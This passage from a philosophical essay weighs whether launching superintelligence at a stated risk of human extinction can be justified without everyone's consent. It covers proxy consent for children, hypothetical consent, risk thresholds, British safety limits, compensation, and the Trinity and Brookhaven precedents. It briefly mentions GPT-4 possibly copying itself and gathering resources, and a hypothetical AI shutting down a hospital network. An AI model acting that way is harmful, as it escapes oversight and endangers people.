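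Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release GPT-5. The odds of the jump are known, but nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk from GPT-5. The jump put four lives at stake, while the release put eight billion at stake. The driver also asked the passengers first, whereas Altman had asked "very few or perhaps none" of the people he might be endangering. Häggström thinks that each of these differences gave Altman a stronger obligation to hold back. Häggström is probably right about the unknown odds and the lack of consent. The difference in stakes is less clear, because advanced AI might also do far more good than getting someone home five minutes early.

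The taxi case is closer to the gamble if one passenger is having a heart attack and saving five minutes might save his life. He tells the driver to jump, so the driver has both a serious reason to hurry and the sick man's full permission. But if the woman beside him says no, the driver wrongs her by jumping anyway, and having asked her first hardly changes that. Unlike the man's neighbour, she can at least get out of the car.

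Yudkowsky and Soares complain that nobody has asked the sick or their families. A company could answer half of that complaint by getting every terminally ill person on Earth to sign a form accepting the danger, but their families would be wronged just as much as before.

Yudkowsky and Soares are harsher about people who privately admit that they would risk every adult and child on the planet for a small chance of their own immortality. They call this "mustache-twirling villainy". Being willing to run a risk wrongs nobody until somebody acts on it, so the description fits someone who builds the machine for that reason. It would be unfair to the man with motor neurone disease, who has only said what he would accept for himself.

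### Do equal odds make a difference?

Under Bostrom's formula, a launch certain to kill nearly everyone would be acceptable if the few survivors lived long enough. One reader of the paper objected to this by imagining a launch that killed 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years each. The reader expected almost everyone to find it morally reprehensible.

Perhaps it sounds so bad because we imagine somebody choosing the survivors. If the builders saved themselves and their friends, the other 97% would have had no chance to gain anything. The reader therefore suggested picking the 3% at random, and even choosing whole groups of friends and relatives together, so that the survivors would not lose everyone they loved.

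Equal odds would remove the complaint about favouritism, but the launch would still be better for some people than for others because they have different amounts to lose. Everyone's expected remaining life would become 42 years (3% of 1,400). The man with two years left would gain 40, his neighbour would lose eight of her 50, and a 20-year-old would lose 18 of 60.

A lottery could benefit everyone and still lack their consent. In "The Survival Lottery" (1975), the philosopher John Harris imagined a society that gives every citizen a number. Whenever one healthy person's organs could save two or more dying patients, a computer picks a number at random and doctors kill the person it belongs to. Everyone has the same odds and can expect to live longer than they would without the scheme. Harris found it surprisingly difficult to say what was wrong with it.

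Consent accounts for a good part of the difficulty. Suppose a thousand adults formed a private club on Harris's terms. Outsiders might think them mad, and the police would certainly intervene, but a member whose number came up could not complain as a conscript could, having agreed to the risk. People in Harris's society would face the same odds without having agreed to them.

The reader also argued that a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone is worse than a lottery certain to kill 97% of people. Each individual faces the same odds in both cases, but the lottery would leave about 240 million survivors, who could have children and rebuild, while the launch would probably leave nobody. That difference should matter to anyone who cares even slightly whether humanity continues, so if the lottery is an atrocity, the launch can hardly be acceptable.

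Bostrom answered that the formula shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to take it to mean that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from letting technology advance, and pointed out that a lottery would leave people with radically unequal outcomes. His first answer is correct. The distinction between killing and letting technology advance matters less if nobody sets out to kill, and the machine instead gives off a by-product that is fatal to a random 97% of people. Most of us would still say that its builders had no right to switch it on. Extinction would avoid the inequality of a lottery, but it would be strange to count that in its favour.

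Few people propose to run a 97% risk, but the same comparison can be made at 5%, the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. A 5% chance of extinction gives each person the same chance of dying as a lottery certain to kill 400 million people. In that lottery, the other 7.6 billion would get their 1,400 years, and nearly everyone's life expectancy would rise enormously. Although some readers will find this lottery less obviously monstrous than the first, it would still kill several times as many people as both world wars together, and many of those killed would have asked to be left out.

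The philosopher Johann Frick has defended a view more favourable to such schemes, that we can justify a risk to someone by showing that it improves their own prospects at the time. Vaccination programmes fit this view. A few children react badly, but nobody can tell in advance which ones, and each child is safer with the vaccine than without it. On this view, equal odds matter because they help to ensure that everyone's prospects improve, but the improvement itself justifies the risk. This justification doesn't require anyone's consent, and a defender who relies on it can't also claim to have the neighbour's permission.

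### Can anyone consent to a system nobody understands?

Roman Yampolskiy thinks that even the man's consent to his own risk is not meaningful. In the Future of Life Institute's 2024 interview *Roman Yampolskiy on Shoggoth, Scaling Laws, and Evidence for AI being Uncontrollable*, he said that people cannot meaningfully consent to an experiment with an unpredictable and unexplainable system because "they don't know what they consenting to".

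1. Valid consent requires the person to understand what they are agreeing to.
2. Nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do or fully explain how it reaches its decisions.
3. So nobody can give valid consent to the building of one.

He supports the second premise with an example from chess. If you could predict every move your opponent would make, you would play as well as they do. A system much more intelligent than we are must therefore surprise us at least some of the time. We might know its goal without knowing how it would achieve it or what it would destroy in the process.

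Yampolskiy (2019) argued in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that advanced AI systems would be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people would not understand some of the explanations they could give. In September 2026 he said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that the inside of such a system is essentially a huge table of numbers. A researcher might find that one of the numbers responds to faces, but would learn little from this about how the whole network reaches a decision.

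The first premise is too demanding because it requires more understanding than medicine does. Scientists still disagree about how general anaesthetics make people unconscious, yet patients validly consent to them every day. A patient needs to know what might happen to her and, as far as anyone can say, how likely it is. The man knows that superintelligence might cure him or kill him and that the odds are uncertain, which is about as much as volunteers in early drug trials know.

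This reply doesn't answer all of Yampolskiy's argument. The worst that an experimental drug can do is fairly easy to describe, and a volunteer can usually stop taking it. Nobody can list everything that a superintelligence might do to the people it controlled. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that some outcomes could be worse than death, and mentioned "digital hell". Someone who accepts whatever a superintelligence may do to him, possibly for centuries and with no way to withdraw, knows far less about what he is agreeing to than someone who accepts a stated risk of dying. Many philosophers doubt that such open-ended consent is binding. John Stuart Mill thought that people could not validly sell themselves into slavery, although he defended their freedom to do almost anything else with their own lives.

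So the man's consent is probably valid for the risk of death, but much less clearly valid for the other risks. Ignorance doesn't weaken his neighbour's refusal in the same way, because she keeps her claim not to be put at risk unless she gives it up. She doesn't have to understand a neural network to decline to live with one, just as a patient doesn't have to study pharmacology to decline a drug.

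Yampolskiy's interviewer, Gus Docker, objected that uncertain predictions are normal and that investors rely on them all the time. Yampolskiy agreed that an investor could sensibly accept an 80% chance of a good profit and a 20% chance of losing the money. But he said a 1% chance that everyone dies was different, and called it "a decision I don't remember voting on". He told Docker that even if he were willing to run such a risk himself, he would have no right to make the decision for eight billion others. This objection would hold even if the machine were perfectly transparent and its 1% chance of killing everyone were known, because people other than its buyers would still need to agree.

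### Who may accept the gamble for a child?

About two billion people, a quarter of humanity, are under 15 and too young to waive a claim to life. Even if every adult accepted the gamble, someone would have to accept it on these children's behalf, which is known as proxy consent.

Parents can consent to an operation on their child, but they have less authority over the child than over themselves. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Jehovah's Witness who had taken her nine-year-old niece out to distribute religious literature. The judges said that even if parents are free to become martyrs themselves, they are not entitled to make martyrs of their children.

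American rules on medical research limit the risk that parents can accept for a child. If a study offers the child no direct benefit, the risk must normally be no more than slightly above that of everyday life. If it does offer a direct benefit, parents may accept a larger risk, provided that the benefit justifies it and the balance of benefit and risk is at least as good for the child as that of the available alternatives.

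The gamble offers children a benefit, so the more permissive rule applies. A six-year-old dying of leukaemia might well qualify under it. Her parents could reasonably think that a 5% risk of death was better for her than any alternative, and they could accept it for her if she were the only one at risk. The neighbour's children are healthy and would do better to wait if research can make the launch safer, so under the research rules their mother could not properly accept the gamble for them now.

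The parents of the dying girl cannot accept a risk for the neighbour's children, because proxy consent depends on a particular relationship with the person at risk. A company's chief executive has no such relationship with other people's children, so he cannot consent for them either.

### Would refusers agree if they reasoned well?

A defender of the gamble may reply that the neighbour's hypothetical consent should be enough. On Bostrom's assumptions, a launch with a 5% risk would raise her expected remaining life from 50 years to 1,330. If she turns this down, the defender says, she must have misunderstood the offer, and a better-informed, more rational version of her would accept it.

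Bostrom does not argue this himself, but the defender could use his point that what people say they want may differ from what is in their interest. This is because they may misunderstand what is rational for them or give the answer that sounds respectable.

Hypothetical consent is sometimes enough to justify acting without someone's actual consent. When surgeons operate on a woman who is unconscious and bleeding heavily after a car crash, nobody thinks they have wronged her. They cannot ask her, she will die if they wait until she wakes, and almost anyone in her position would want them to operate. They are also acting for her own good, on the best available guess about her wishes.

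In a Canadian case, a doctor's guess about what a reasonable patient would want could not replace what his patient had said. Georgette Malette was unconscious when she arrived at an Ontario hospital after a crash in 1979. A nurse found a card in her purse saying that she was a Jehovah's Witness and would not accept blood under any circumstances. Dr David Shulman gave her a transfusion anyway, because he believed she would die without one, and she recovered. She sued him for battery and won $20,000. The Court of Appeal for Ontario upheld the award in 1990, although the judges accepted that Shulman had acted competently and in good faith, and most people would say that his decision was better for her than her own.

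Some refusers have put their refusal in writing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a statement signed in late 2025 by tens of thousands of people, from leading researchers to members of the public. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe. Their refusal is conditional, and some of them may be hoping for the same cures as the man, but a company that launched a superintelligence tomorrow could not claim that it had to guess their wishes.

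Most people haven't agreed to the risk, and we can't presume their consent as we might for the unconscious woman in the ambulance, because they are awake and could be asked. The man would lose a great deal by waiting for their answer because he is facing an emergency, but the defender needs the consent of his neighbour, who isn't facing one.

Häggström suspects that the average person, asked what chance of an AI apocalypse would be worth accepting for a life of 1,000 years, would dismiss the question as crazy rather than answer 95%, or even 1%. This is a guess, and people might become more interested after thinking about it. He warns against telling them that they are confused and that their "true preferences" favour a launch, which he calls a kind of paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he opposes it when it means a 95% risk of killing everyone. He would instead ask for the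 agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

The best-known objection to hypothetical consent is Ronald Dworkin's. John Rawls had argued that principles of justice are the ones people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin replied in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He imagined owning a painting without knowing it was valuable. If you had offered him $100 for it on Monday, he would have accepted. On Tuesday he learns what it is worth. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday does not entitle you to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

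A defender of the gamble could object that Dworkin's owner would have agreed out of ignorance, whereas the neighbour would agree if she were better informed. But reversing the example doesn't change the conclusion. Suppose the painting is worthless, its owner wrongly believes it is a masterpiece, and you offer him $1,000. He would accept if he knew the truth, and he would be better off. His mistake gives you a reason to show him the evidence, but you still may not take the painting and leave the money, even if he refuses to sell after seeing it.

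Dworkin did think that hypothetical agreements could be useful in another way. Two people playing poker discover halfway through a hand that the pack is a card short. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other refuses because he is winning. The first player might say that the other would have agreed before the game to abandon any hand played with a short pack. The winning player never made that agreement, so he breaks no promise by refusing. The first player's point is that abandoning the hand is so plainly fair that only someone who stood to gain from playing on would object.

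A defender could use hypothetical consent like this to argue that the gamble is fair, but the argument would then depend on whether it really is. One test is what people would choose if they didn't know whether they were the dying man, his neighbour or anyone else now alive. If another year of research could remove a 10% danger, as in the earlier example, they would wait, because fewer than one in a hundred of them would die in that year. They might launch if more research could achieve nothing, but the defender would have to show that it couldn't.

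The claim that the neighbour would agree if she reasoned well has the same problem. She would gain from a launch at 5% only if the alternative is never launching. If she can wait for a safer launch, she may reason well and still refuse.

She could be wrong. Delay might achieve nothing, or companies in another country might launch first and less carefully. But adults are often wrong about dangerous medical choices too, and English law still lets a competent patient refuse treatment for reasons that are "rational or irrational, or for no reason at all". Someone who thinks the cures matter more than her refusal can still argue for overriding it, much as a government takes a farmer's land for a railway. But the government doesn't claim that the farmer agreed to sell, and it normally has to compensate him.

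## If everyone could veto a risk, would anything be allowed?

If the neighbour can forbid a company from endangering her with superintelligence, it seems she can also forbid the man with motor neurone disease from driving past her house, since his car might kill her and she never agreed to that risk. She could stop airlines from flying over the town and power companies from burning coal upwind of it, and everyone else could veto the risks she imposes on them. The veto problem is that almost nothing would be allowed if every risk needed the consent of everyone exposed to it.

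Playing Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger violates his rights even if the gun doesn't fire, but driving carefully past his house does not, although the car might kill him. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the chance of violating someone's rights must be for an action to be allowed.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines everyone using their veto. I stop you from heating your house with coal, you stop me from driving, and we end up in "a society of stalemates". Weakening the veto creates a different problem, which Häggström takes from Hansson's later work. People who can't opt out of a large project haven't given informed consent to it, but if everyone affected can veto such projects, none will go ahead. Häggström is a severe critic of the AI companies, but he accepts this dilemma and concludes that the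 medical idea of informed consent doesn't suit engineering on this scale. He would ask for democratic consent instead.

A defender of the gamble is right that the neighbour's lack of consent alone can't rule out superintelligence, since nobody asked her about the cars and power stations she puts up with either. But there must be some reason why driving is permissible and Russian roulette isn't, and the defender still has to show that the gamble is more like driving.

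### How small a chance is small enough?

One simple answer is to set a threshold. People might be free to impose a risk of death below one in a million, say, but need consent for anything higher. Nozick found this hard to square with a belief in rights. Stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so even a tiny harm can violate rights if it is certain to happen. It would be odd if the chance of a much worse harm had to reach some minimum before it could do the same. Hansson agrees that the number would have to come from somewhere other than a theory of rights.

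*Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (Smith, 2024) discusses two further difficulties. Suppose someone has 100,000 revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet. He picks one at random, spins the cylinder, points it at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger for fun. With six chambers in each gun, the chance of killing the man is one in 600,000. If the threshold for permissible risk were one in 500,000, pulling the trigger would be allowed. Yet a passer-by may surely use force to stop him. Making toast also carries a minute risk of starting a fire that kills the people next door, but nobody may use force to stop someone from making toast.

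The philosopher David McCarthy raises the other difficulty. A man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he tips it into a pond that he shares with one neighbour, she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmed. If he tips it into a river, each of the million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance. If imposing a risk violates a person's rights only when their chance of harm is above a threshold somewhere between those two, he violates somebody's rights by using the pond but nobody's by using the river, although using the river carries a nearly two-in-three chance of harming someone.

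Superintelligence is like the river example, except that either everyone would die or no one would. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, with eight billion people alive, amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He doesn't say that this alone makes the risk forbidden. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can lead to strange conclusions, as in Pascal's wager, where any chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. Decision theorists still disagree about when to trust such calculations.

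A defender could also point out that 8,000 people die worldwide in little more than an hour. If a launch with a one-in-a-million risk brought the cures forward by a single day, it would save far more people than it would be expected to kill. This is a good reply at that level of risk, but a 1% risk means 80 million expected deaths, about as many as occur worldwide in 15 months, and a 10% risk means 800 million, about 13 years' worth. A company facing a 1% risk would have to make its system 10,000 times safer to reach the one-in-a-million threshold.

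### What safety regulators allow

Regulators have to set numerical limits on risk even if philosophers can't justify them. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which oversees workplace and industrial safety in Great Britain, set out its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* in 2001. HSE treats a risk of death below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. It treats a risk above one in 10,000 a year for members of the public, or one in 1,000 for workers, as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons. Between these limits, people may have to tolerate the risk, but the operator must keep it as low as is reasonably practicable and review it periodically.

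| Risk | Chance of death for each person exposed |
|---|---|
| Gas supply in Great Britain, 1994–1999 | 1 in 1,510,000 a year |
| HSE's guideline for a broadly acceptable risk | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| HSE's limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| HSE's limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Superintelligence with a 1% chance of extinction | 1 in 100, once |
| Superintelligence with a 10% chance of extinction | 1 in 10, once |

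HSE's limits apply every year, whereas a launch happens once. Someone who lived for a century next to a factory that exposed them to the highest risk HSE normally permits for the public would run a total risk of about 1%. A launch with a 1% risk would therefore impose a century of that exposure all at once, and a launch with a 10% risk would impose about a thousand years of it. In practice, hardly anyone faces a risk near the limit, as the figure for gas shows.

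HSE is stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. It proposes that no major industrial site should have more than a one-in-5,000 chance a year of an accident that kills 50 people or more. The figure comes from a study of the industrial plants on Canvey Island in the Thames, whose risks ministers had judged just tolerable. HSE says the limit applies directly only to sites of that kind. If it were extended to other risks and fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an accident that killed eight billion people would be about one in 800 billion a year. HSE also thinks society rejects some hazards because their consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood".

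The defender can reasonably reply that HSE calls its limits guidelines, and that the benefits it had in mind were things like jobs, cheaper goods and a reliable water supply. HSE also points out that electricity kills people every year and saves many more. An end to ageing might well count as an exceptional reason. But even in the tolerable range, a company has to show that it has made the risk as low as is reasonably practicable. If another year of safety research could halve the danger, a company that launched now would fail that test.

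### Weighing the reasons for a risk

According to Smith, McCarthy holds that imposing any risk, however small, infringes a right, but that the infringement is permissible if the reasons for it sufficiently outweigh the burden on the person exposed. Suppose you suddenly fall ill and can survive only by taking a drug from someone else's supply, with no time to ask. Taking the drug infringes the owner's rights, but it is still permissible.

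Smith objects that this makes rights too easy to override. If making toast infringes the rights of everyone next door, then wanting toast must be enough to justify infringing them. McCarthy also has to explain why making toast is permissible and playing the game with 100,000 revolvers isn't. He says the player intends to impose a risk of death and the person making toast doesn't. But suppose the toaster is broken, and a stranger offers a slice of toast to anyone who will play the game. A man who plays only to get the toast behaves just as badly as one who plays in order to impose the risk.

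Smith thinks the difference depends on how abnormal the harm would be. If a toaster burns down a house, it has developed a fault or something else has gone wrong that needs explaining. A revolver that fires when the loaded chamber comes round is working normally. The same test could be applied to superintelligence. If the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is right about present methods, extinction would be the normal result of using them, and a launch would resemble Russian roulette. If engineers had solved alignment and only a freak failure could cause a disaster, a launch would be more like using a toaster, though with far more at stake.

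McCarthy's view helps the defender more, because the reasons for building superintelligence are much better than a wish for toast and include the lives of millions of people who will otherwise die. But the neighbour could lose her life, whereas the owner of the drug loses some medicine, and on McCarthy's view the defender would have to justify eight billion infringements, not one. The reasons must also support launching now rather than a few years later, when it may be safer, and launching soon matters far more to the man than to most people.

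One of Hansson's examples supports the man's case. Gas is leaking inside a chemical plant. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas outdoors, where each of 10,000 residents will have a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Sending in the repairman would cause fewer deaths on average (0.9 against 10), but Hansson thinks a rational manager might refuse because it would be unfair to put so much of the danger on one person. By the same reasoning, perhaps healthy people should accept a small risk so that the man doesn't face near-certain death alone. The analogy is weak because the manager would be sending the repairman to a likely death, and nobody is doing that to the man. Each resident's risk is also only a tenth of what each person would face from a launch with a 1% risk.

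The legal philosopher John Oberdiek, in *Imposing Risk* (2017), would ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allowed the gamble. As Kenneth Simons explains in a Jotwell review of the book, each person weighs the benefits and burdens for themselves, so a company can't defeat the neighbour's objection by adding up everybody else's gains. Unlike McCarthy, Oberdiek thinks a justified risk doesn't infringe anyone's rights, because he sees rights as the conclusions of moral argument.

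If we compare people one at a time, the man may have the stronger complaint. Suppose a launch has a 10% chance of curing him in time and a 1% chance of killing everyone. A ban would take away his 10% chance of survival, while a launch would expose the woman to a 1% chance of death. She can reply that the company would be endangering her but only failing to rescue him, and that most people think endangering someone needs a stronger justification. That reply carries some weight when the risk is 1%. If the risk were 10%, she would hardly need it, because she would stand to lose as large a chance of life as he stood to gain, and so would each of her children.

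Oberdiek's critics might say that his test forbids too much, since people who never travel by car could reject a principle that allows driving. He answers that even the Amish, who reject modern transport, benefit from a more general principle that allows any activity with similar risks and benefits, so they couldn't reasonably reject it. Simons finds this promising but suspects that it brings back the adding-up that Oberdiek wanted to avoid. His answer also supports the gamble less than it supports driving. Society can permit thousands of activities as dangerous as driving and survive them all, but it would probably not survive permitting 69 projects that each had an independent 1% chance of causing extinction.

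Oberdiek's account of why imposing a risk is wrong doesn't fit this case very well. He thinks a risk wrongs people even when no harm follows, because it narrows their options, as a hidden trap takes away the option of stepping safely where it lies. Simons imagines a surgeon who leaves a sponge inside a patient. It might kill her at any time, and nothing she does will change the odds. The surgeon has wronged her badly, but hardly by making some of her choices less safe. Similarly, nothing in the neighbour's daily life would affect her risk from a superintelligence. Her complaint is simply that it might kill her and her children.

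### Can a company pay for the danger?

Another solution is to allow dangerous activities and compensate anyone they hurt. Endörfer, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, sees this as a compromise for activities that are highly beneficial, because banning them would cost too much and leaving their victims with nothing would be unfair. Most countries treat driving this way. Drivers must carry insurance, and the insurer pays the injured pedestrian. (Nozick applied a similar idea to people whom a ban stops from doing something risky.)

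Money is a poor substitute for a life, even for ordinary accidents. Holm, in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, argues that thresholds and duties of compensation both face serious practical problems. Holm thinks that without a good account of the threshold, the veto problem seems to defeat the idea of a right against risk. The neighbour could accept this and still object, because she would keep her right not to be killed.

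After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. Liability also makes companies careful only if they expect to pay damages. A company that would go bankrupt after killing 10,000 people has no further financial reason to avoid killing eight billion.

The company could pay in advance instead. Charles Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, so paying the neighbour for a 1% chance of losing her remaining 50 years would cost $125,000. At American values, paying everyone on Earth for a 1% risk would cost roughly $800 trillion, which is several times what the world economy produces in a year. Paying people in poor countries less would be cheaper, but it would mean valuing their lives less than other people's. The neighbour might also refuse the money, and since an advance payment settles the matter only if she accepts it, the company would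 still need her consent.

Compensation could still work for smaller AI disasters. If an AI system shut down a hospital network and several hundred patients died, courts could make the AI system's owner pay their families.

### Fair exchange

Hansson starts from the presumption that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and asks what could override it. A greater total benefit is not enough, because that would let a factory poison its neighbors whenever the rest of the country gained more than they lost. But requiring that each risk benefit everyone exposed to it would forbid too much. A pedestrian in Stockholm gains nothing from a particular stranger being allowed to drive there, so she could veto that stranger's driving and, by the same reasoning, every other driver's.

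Hansson's solution is to look at the whole practice. We each accept the danger from the other's driving, and we are both better off. People can also exchange different risks. You might live beside a factory whose products you never buy, while people in another town live beside the factory that makes something you use. Hansson would allow both factories if the overall system of risks works to everyone's advantage.

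Hansson then adds another condition, because a system can work to people's advantage and still be plainly unfair. In a society where one class does all the dangerous work and another enjoys most of the benefits, the workers might still be slightly better off than they would be outside society altogether. So his final rule, which he calls preliminary, is that nobody should be exposed to a risk unless it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. A company would have to justify exposing this particular woman to the risk, not just show that the risk was worth taking on the whole.

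The defender's best case is that the neighbour, unlike residents beside a polluting factory, might gain as much from superintelligence as anybody. On Bostrom's figures, even a launch with a 5% risk would greatly lengthen her expected life and her children's. If society may expose her to traffic without her consent because traffic is part of a fair exchange, perhaps it may expose her to superintelligence for the same reason.

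But the class example shows that Hansson can't be comparing the neighbour's position only with having nothing. The workers were better off than they would have been outside society, yet the system was still unfair. Likewise, it isn't enough for the company to show that launching now is better for the neighbour than never having superintelligence. If waiting a few years would make superintelligence much safer, launching now gives the dying most of the advantage and exposes her to an avoidable danger for their sake. The cures would also have to reach her and people far poorer than she is, which the company could promise but might not deliver.

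A general difficulty with Hansson's rule is that somebody has to decide what counts as a person's advantage. With driving, people can settle much of the argument using accident figures. With superintelligence, researchers' estimates of the danger range from 0% to 70%, and people value very long lives differently. The neighbour has little protection if the company can rely on its own estimate, but relying on hers instead would give her back her veto.

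Driving is also an exchange that people can revise, whereas nobody would be left to make changes after an extinction. When too many pedestrians die, governments lower speed limits or require better brakes, and the survivors benefit from what everyone has learned.

A future launch might carry a low risk, come when further research is achieving little, and be run by a company that has bound itself to share the cures. The neighbour would then have a much weaker complaint, even if she still said no. Very few of the estimates researchers give today would support a launch on those terms.

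### The Trinity test

Physicists have twice had to judge whether an experiment could kill everyone. The first time began in Berkeley in 1942, when a small group was discussing how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might set off more fusion until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was alarmed enough to go and tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

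Hans Bethe, who was also in the group, said in a 1991 interview that he did the calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" (transcript in Horgan, 2015, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Emil Konopinski later did a more thorough calculation, and he, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the results in 1946, after the test.

They compared the energy that fusion would add to a region of hot air with the energy the region would lose as radiation. The reaction can spread only if the region gains more than it loses. They made pessimistic assumptions wherever they were unsure, including about how readily nitrogen nuclei would react, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. At the most extreme temperatures, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres to produce those temperatures, according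 to the summary reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Even then, the hot air would lose energy in another way that would stop the reaction.

The bomb exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. Enrico Fermi had jokingly taken bets on whether it would ignite the atmosphere. Bethe told Horgan that his only worry was whether a part he had helped design would work.

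In 1959 Compton gave the writer Pearl Buck a more disturbing account, telling her it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million. Bethe said that Buck had misunderstood Compton, and later suggested that Compton had made the number up. Kent points out that Compton never seems to have corrected the number, and nothing in the 1946 report could have produced it.

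The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-three-million chance would have meant nearly 800. The comparison with Nazi slavery was also out of date by the time of the test, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier.

If Bethe was right, the test put the atmosphere in no danger, so there was no such risk for anyone to consent to. But if Compton really believed his number, he accepted thousands of expected deaths on behalf of people who didn't know the bomb existed. Either way, a handful of scientists and officials decided in secret. Their decision was less reckless than it sounds because they understood nuclear collisions well enough to calculate the worst case, but nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence.

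Häggström draws a different parallel, between the 1946 report and OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The 1946 report ended by saying that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable". OpenAI's report said that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that the risks needed further research. OpenAI released the model anyway. GPT-4 didn't cause a catastrophe, but OpenAI had decided for everyone else that the remaining doubt was small enough.

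### Particle colliders

The second occasion, in 1999, was more public. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start a collider that would smash gold nuclei together at very high energies. Some people feared that it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter made partly of strange quarks. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it would attract and absorb ordinary nuclei, and might keep growing until it had consumed the Earth.

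Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this couldn't happen. Two groups also looked for evidence that didn't depend so heavily on theory. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. From this, Busza and colleagues calculated upper limits on the chance of disaster over the collider's planned ten years, ranging from one in 100,000 to one in 50 billion depending on their assumptions. Dar and colleagues used the rate at which stars explode and got a main limit of one in 50 million.

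Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thought these limits were much less reassuring than they sounded. With six billion people alive at the time, a one in 50 million chance of killing everyone meant 120 expected deaths, and a one in 100,000 chance meant 60,000. He doubted that any government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public, and argued that an equivalent risk should be no more acceptable. He compared the collider with British rules on radioactive waste and concluded that the chance of destroying the world should be far below one in a million billion a year.

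Kent also found that the experts had misread their own results. In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues gave a weaker limit of about one in 10,000 and said it left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that their limit showed the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years, but a limit of one in 50 million for each ten years would allow a more than 60% chance of destruction over that time. After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues withdrew their reassurances and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiment, partly on the basis of the first version. He knew of no attempt to get new approval.

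Kent's figures are upper limits, not estimates of how likely the disaster was. He says that if current physics is right, the true risk was zero. In their revised paper, Busza and colleagues stressed that they found the theoretical arguments convincing enough on their own. Kent allows that this position may be defensible, but points out that it wasn't the case they first made to the public. He objected to people who treated the limits as reassuring enough by themselves. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the panel at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. It is hard to see why, since regulators routinely use expected deaths to assess smaller accidents, though Häggström's doubts about tiny probabilities apply here too.

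Some of those involved proposed an asteroid test, which would allow an artificial risk of extinction if it were smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, around one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger doesn't entitle anyone to add an avoidable one. Everyone now alive will die within about 120 years anyway, he noted, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year couldn't justify this by saying that their deaths were a small share of the total. His reply also works against people who defend the gamble on superintelligence only by saying that we are all going to die, but not against those who say superintelligence would prevent those deaths, because the collider offered no such benefit.

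The collider ran for more than two decades without harming the planet. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the decision to run it was sound, because if it had destroyed the planet, nobody would have been left to observe that.

Both groups of physicists said their experiments were safe. They didn't argue that a bomb or a discovery was worth a 5% chance of ending the world, and it is hard to imagine a government letting them proceed if they had. The median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers is 5,000 times the weakest limit in the revised collider paper. A company that launched superintelligence at that level of risk could not cite Trinity or Brookhaven as a precedent.

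Kent wanted governments to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone planned a dangerous experiment, and to consult experts who had no stake in it. For superintelligence, governments would have to set that limit well before a company had a finished system and faced pressure from investors waiting to be paid and dying patients asking it to hurry.

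## Does a ban wrong the people who would have taken the gamble?

The man with motor neurone disease never agreed to a ban on superintelligence, just as his neighbour never agreed to a launch. If nobody may expose her to a risk of death without her consent, he can fairly ask why a government may take away his chance of survival without his. His complaint is a symmetry argument:

1. It is wrong to impose death, or a serious risk of death, on people who have not consented.
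2. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.
3. Many of the dying have not agreed to a ban, so a ban would impose death on people who have not consented.
4. So a refuser who obtains a ban wrongs the willing, just as they would wrong her by launching.

If he is right, consent gives no reason to prefer a ban to a launch, and the two sides have to argue about something else, such as how many people would die either way.

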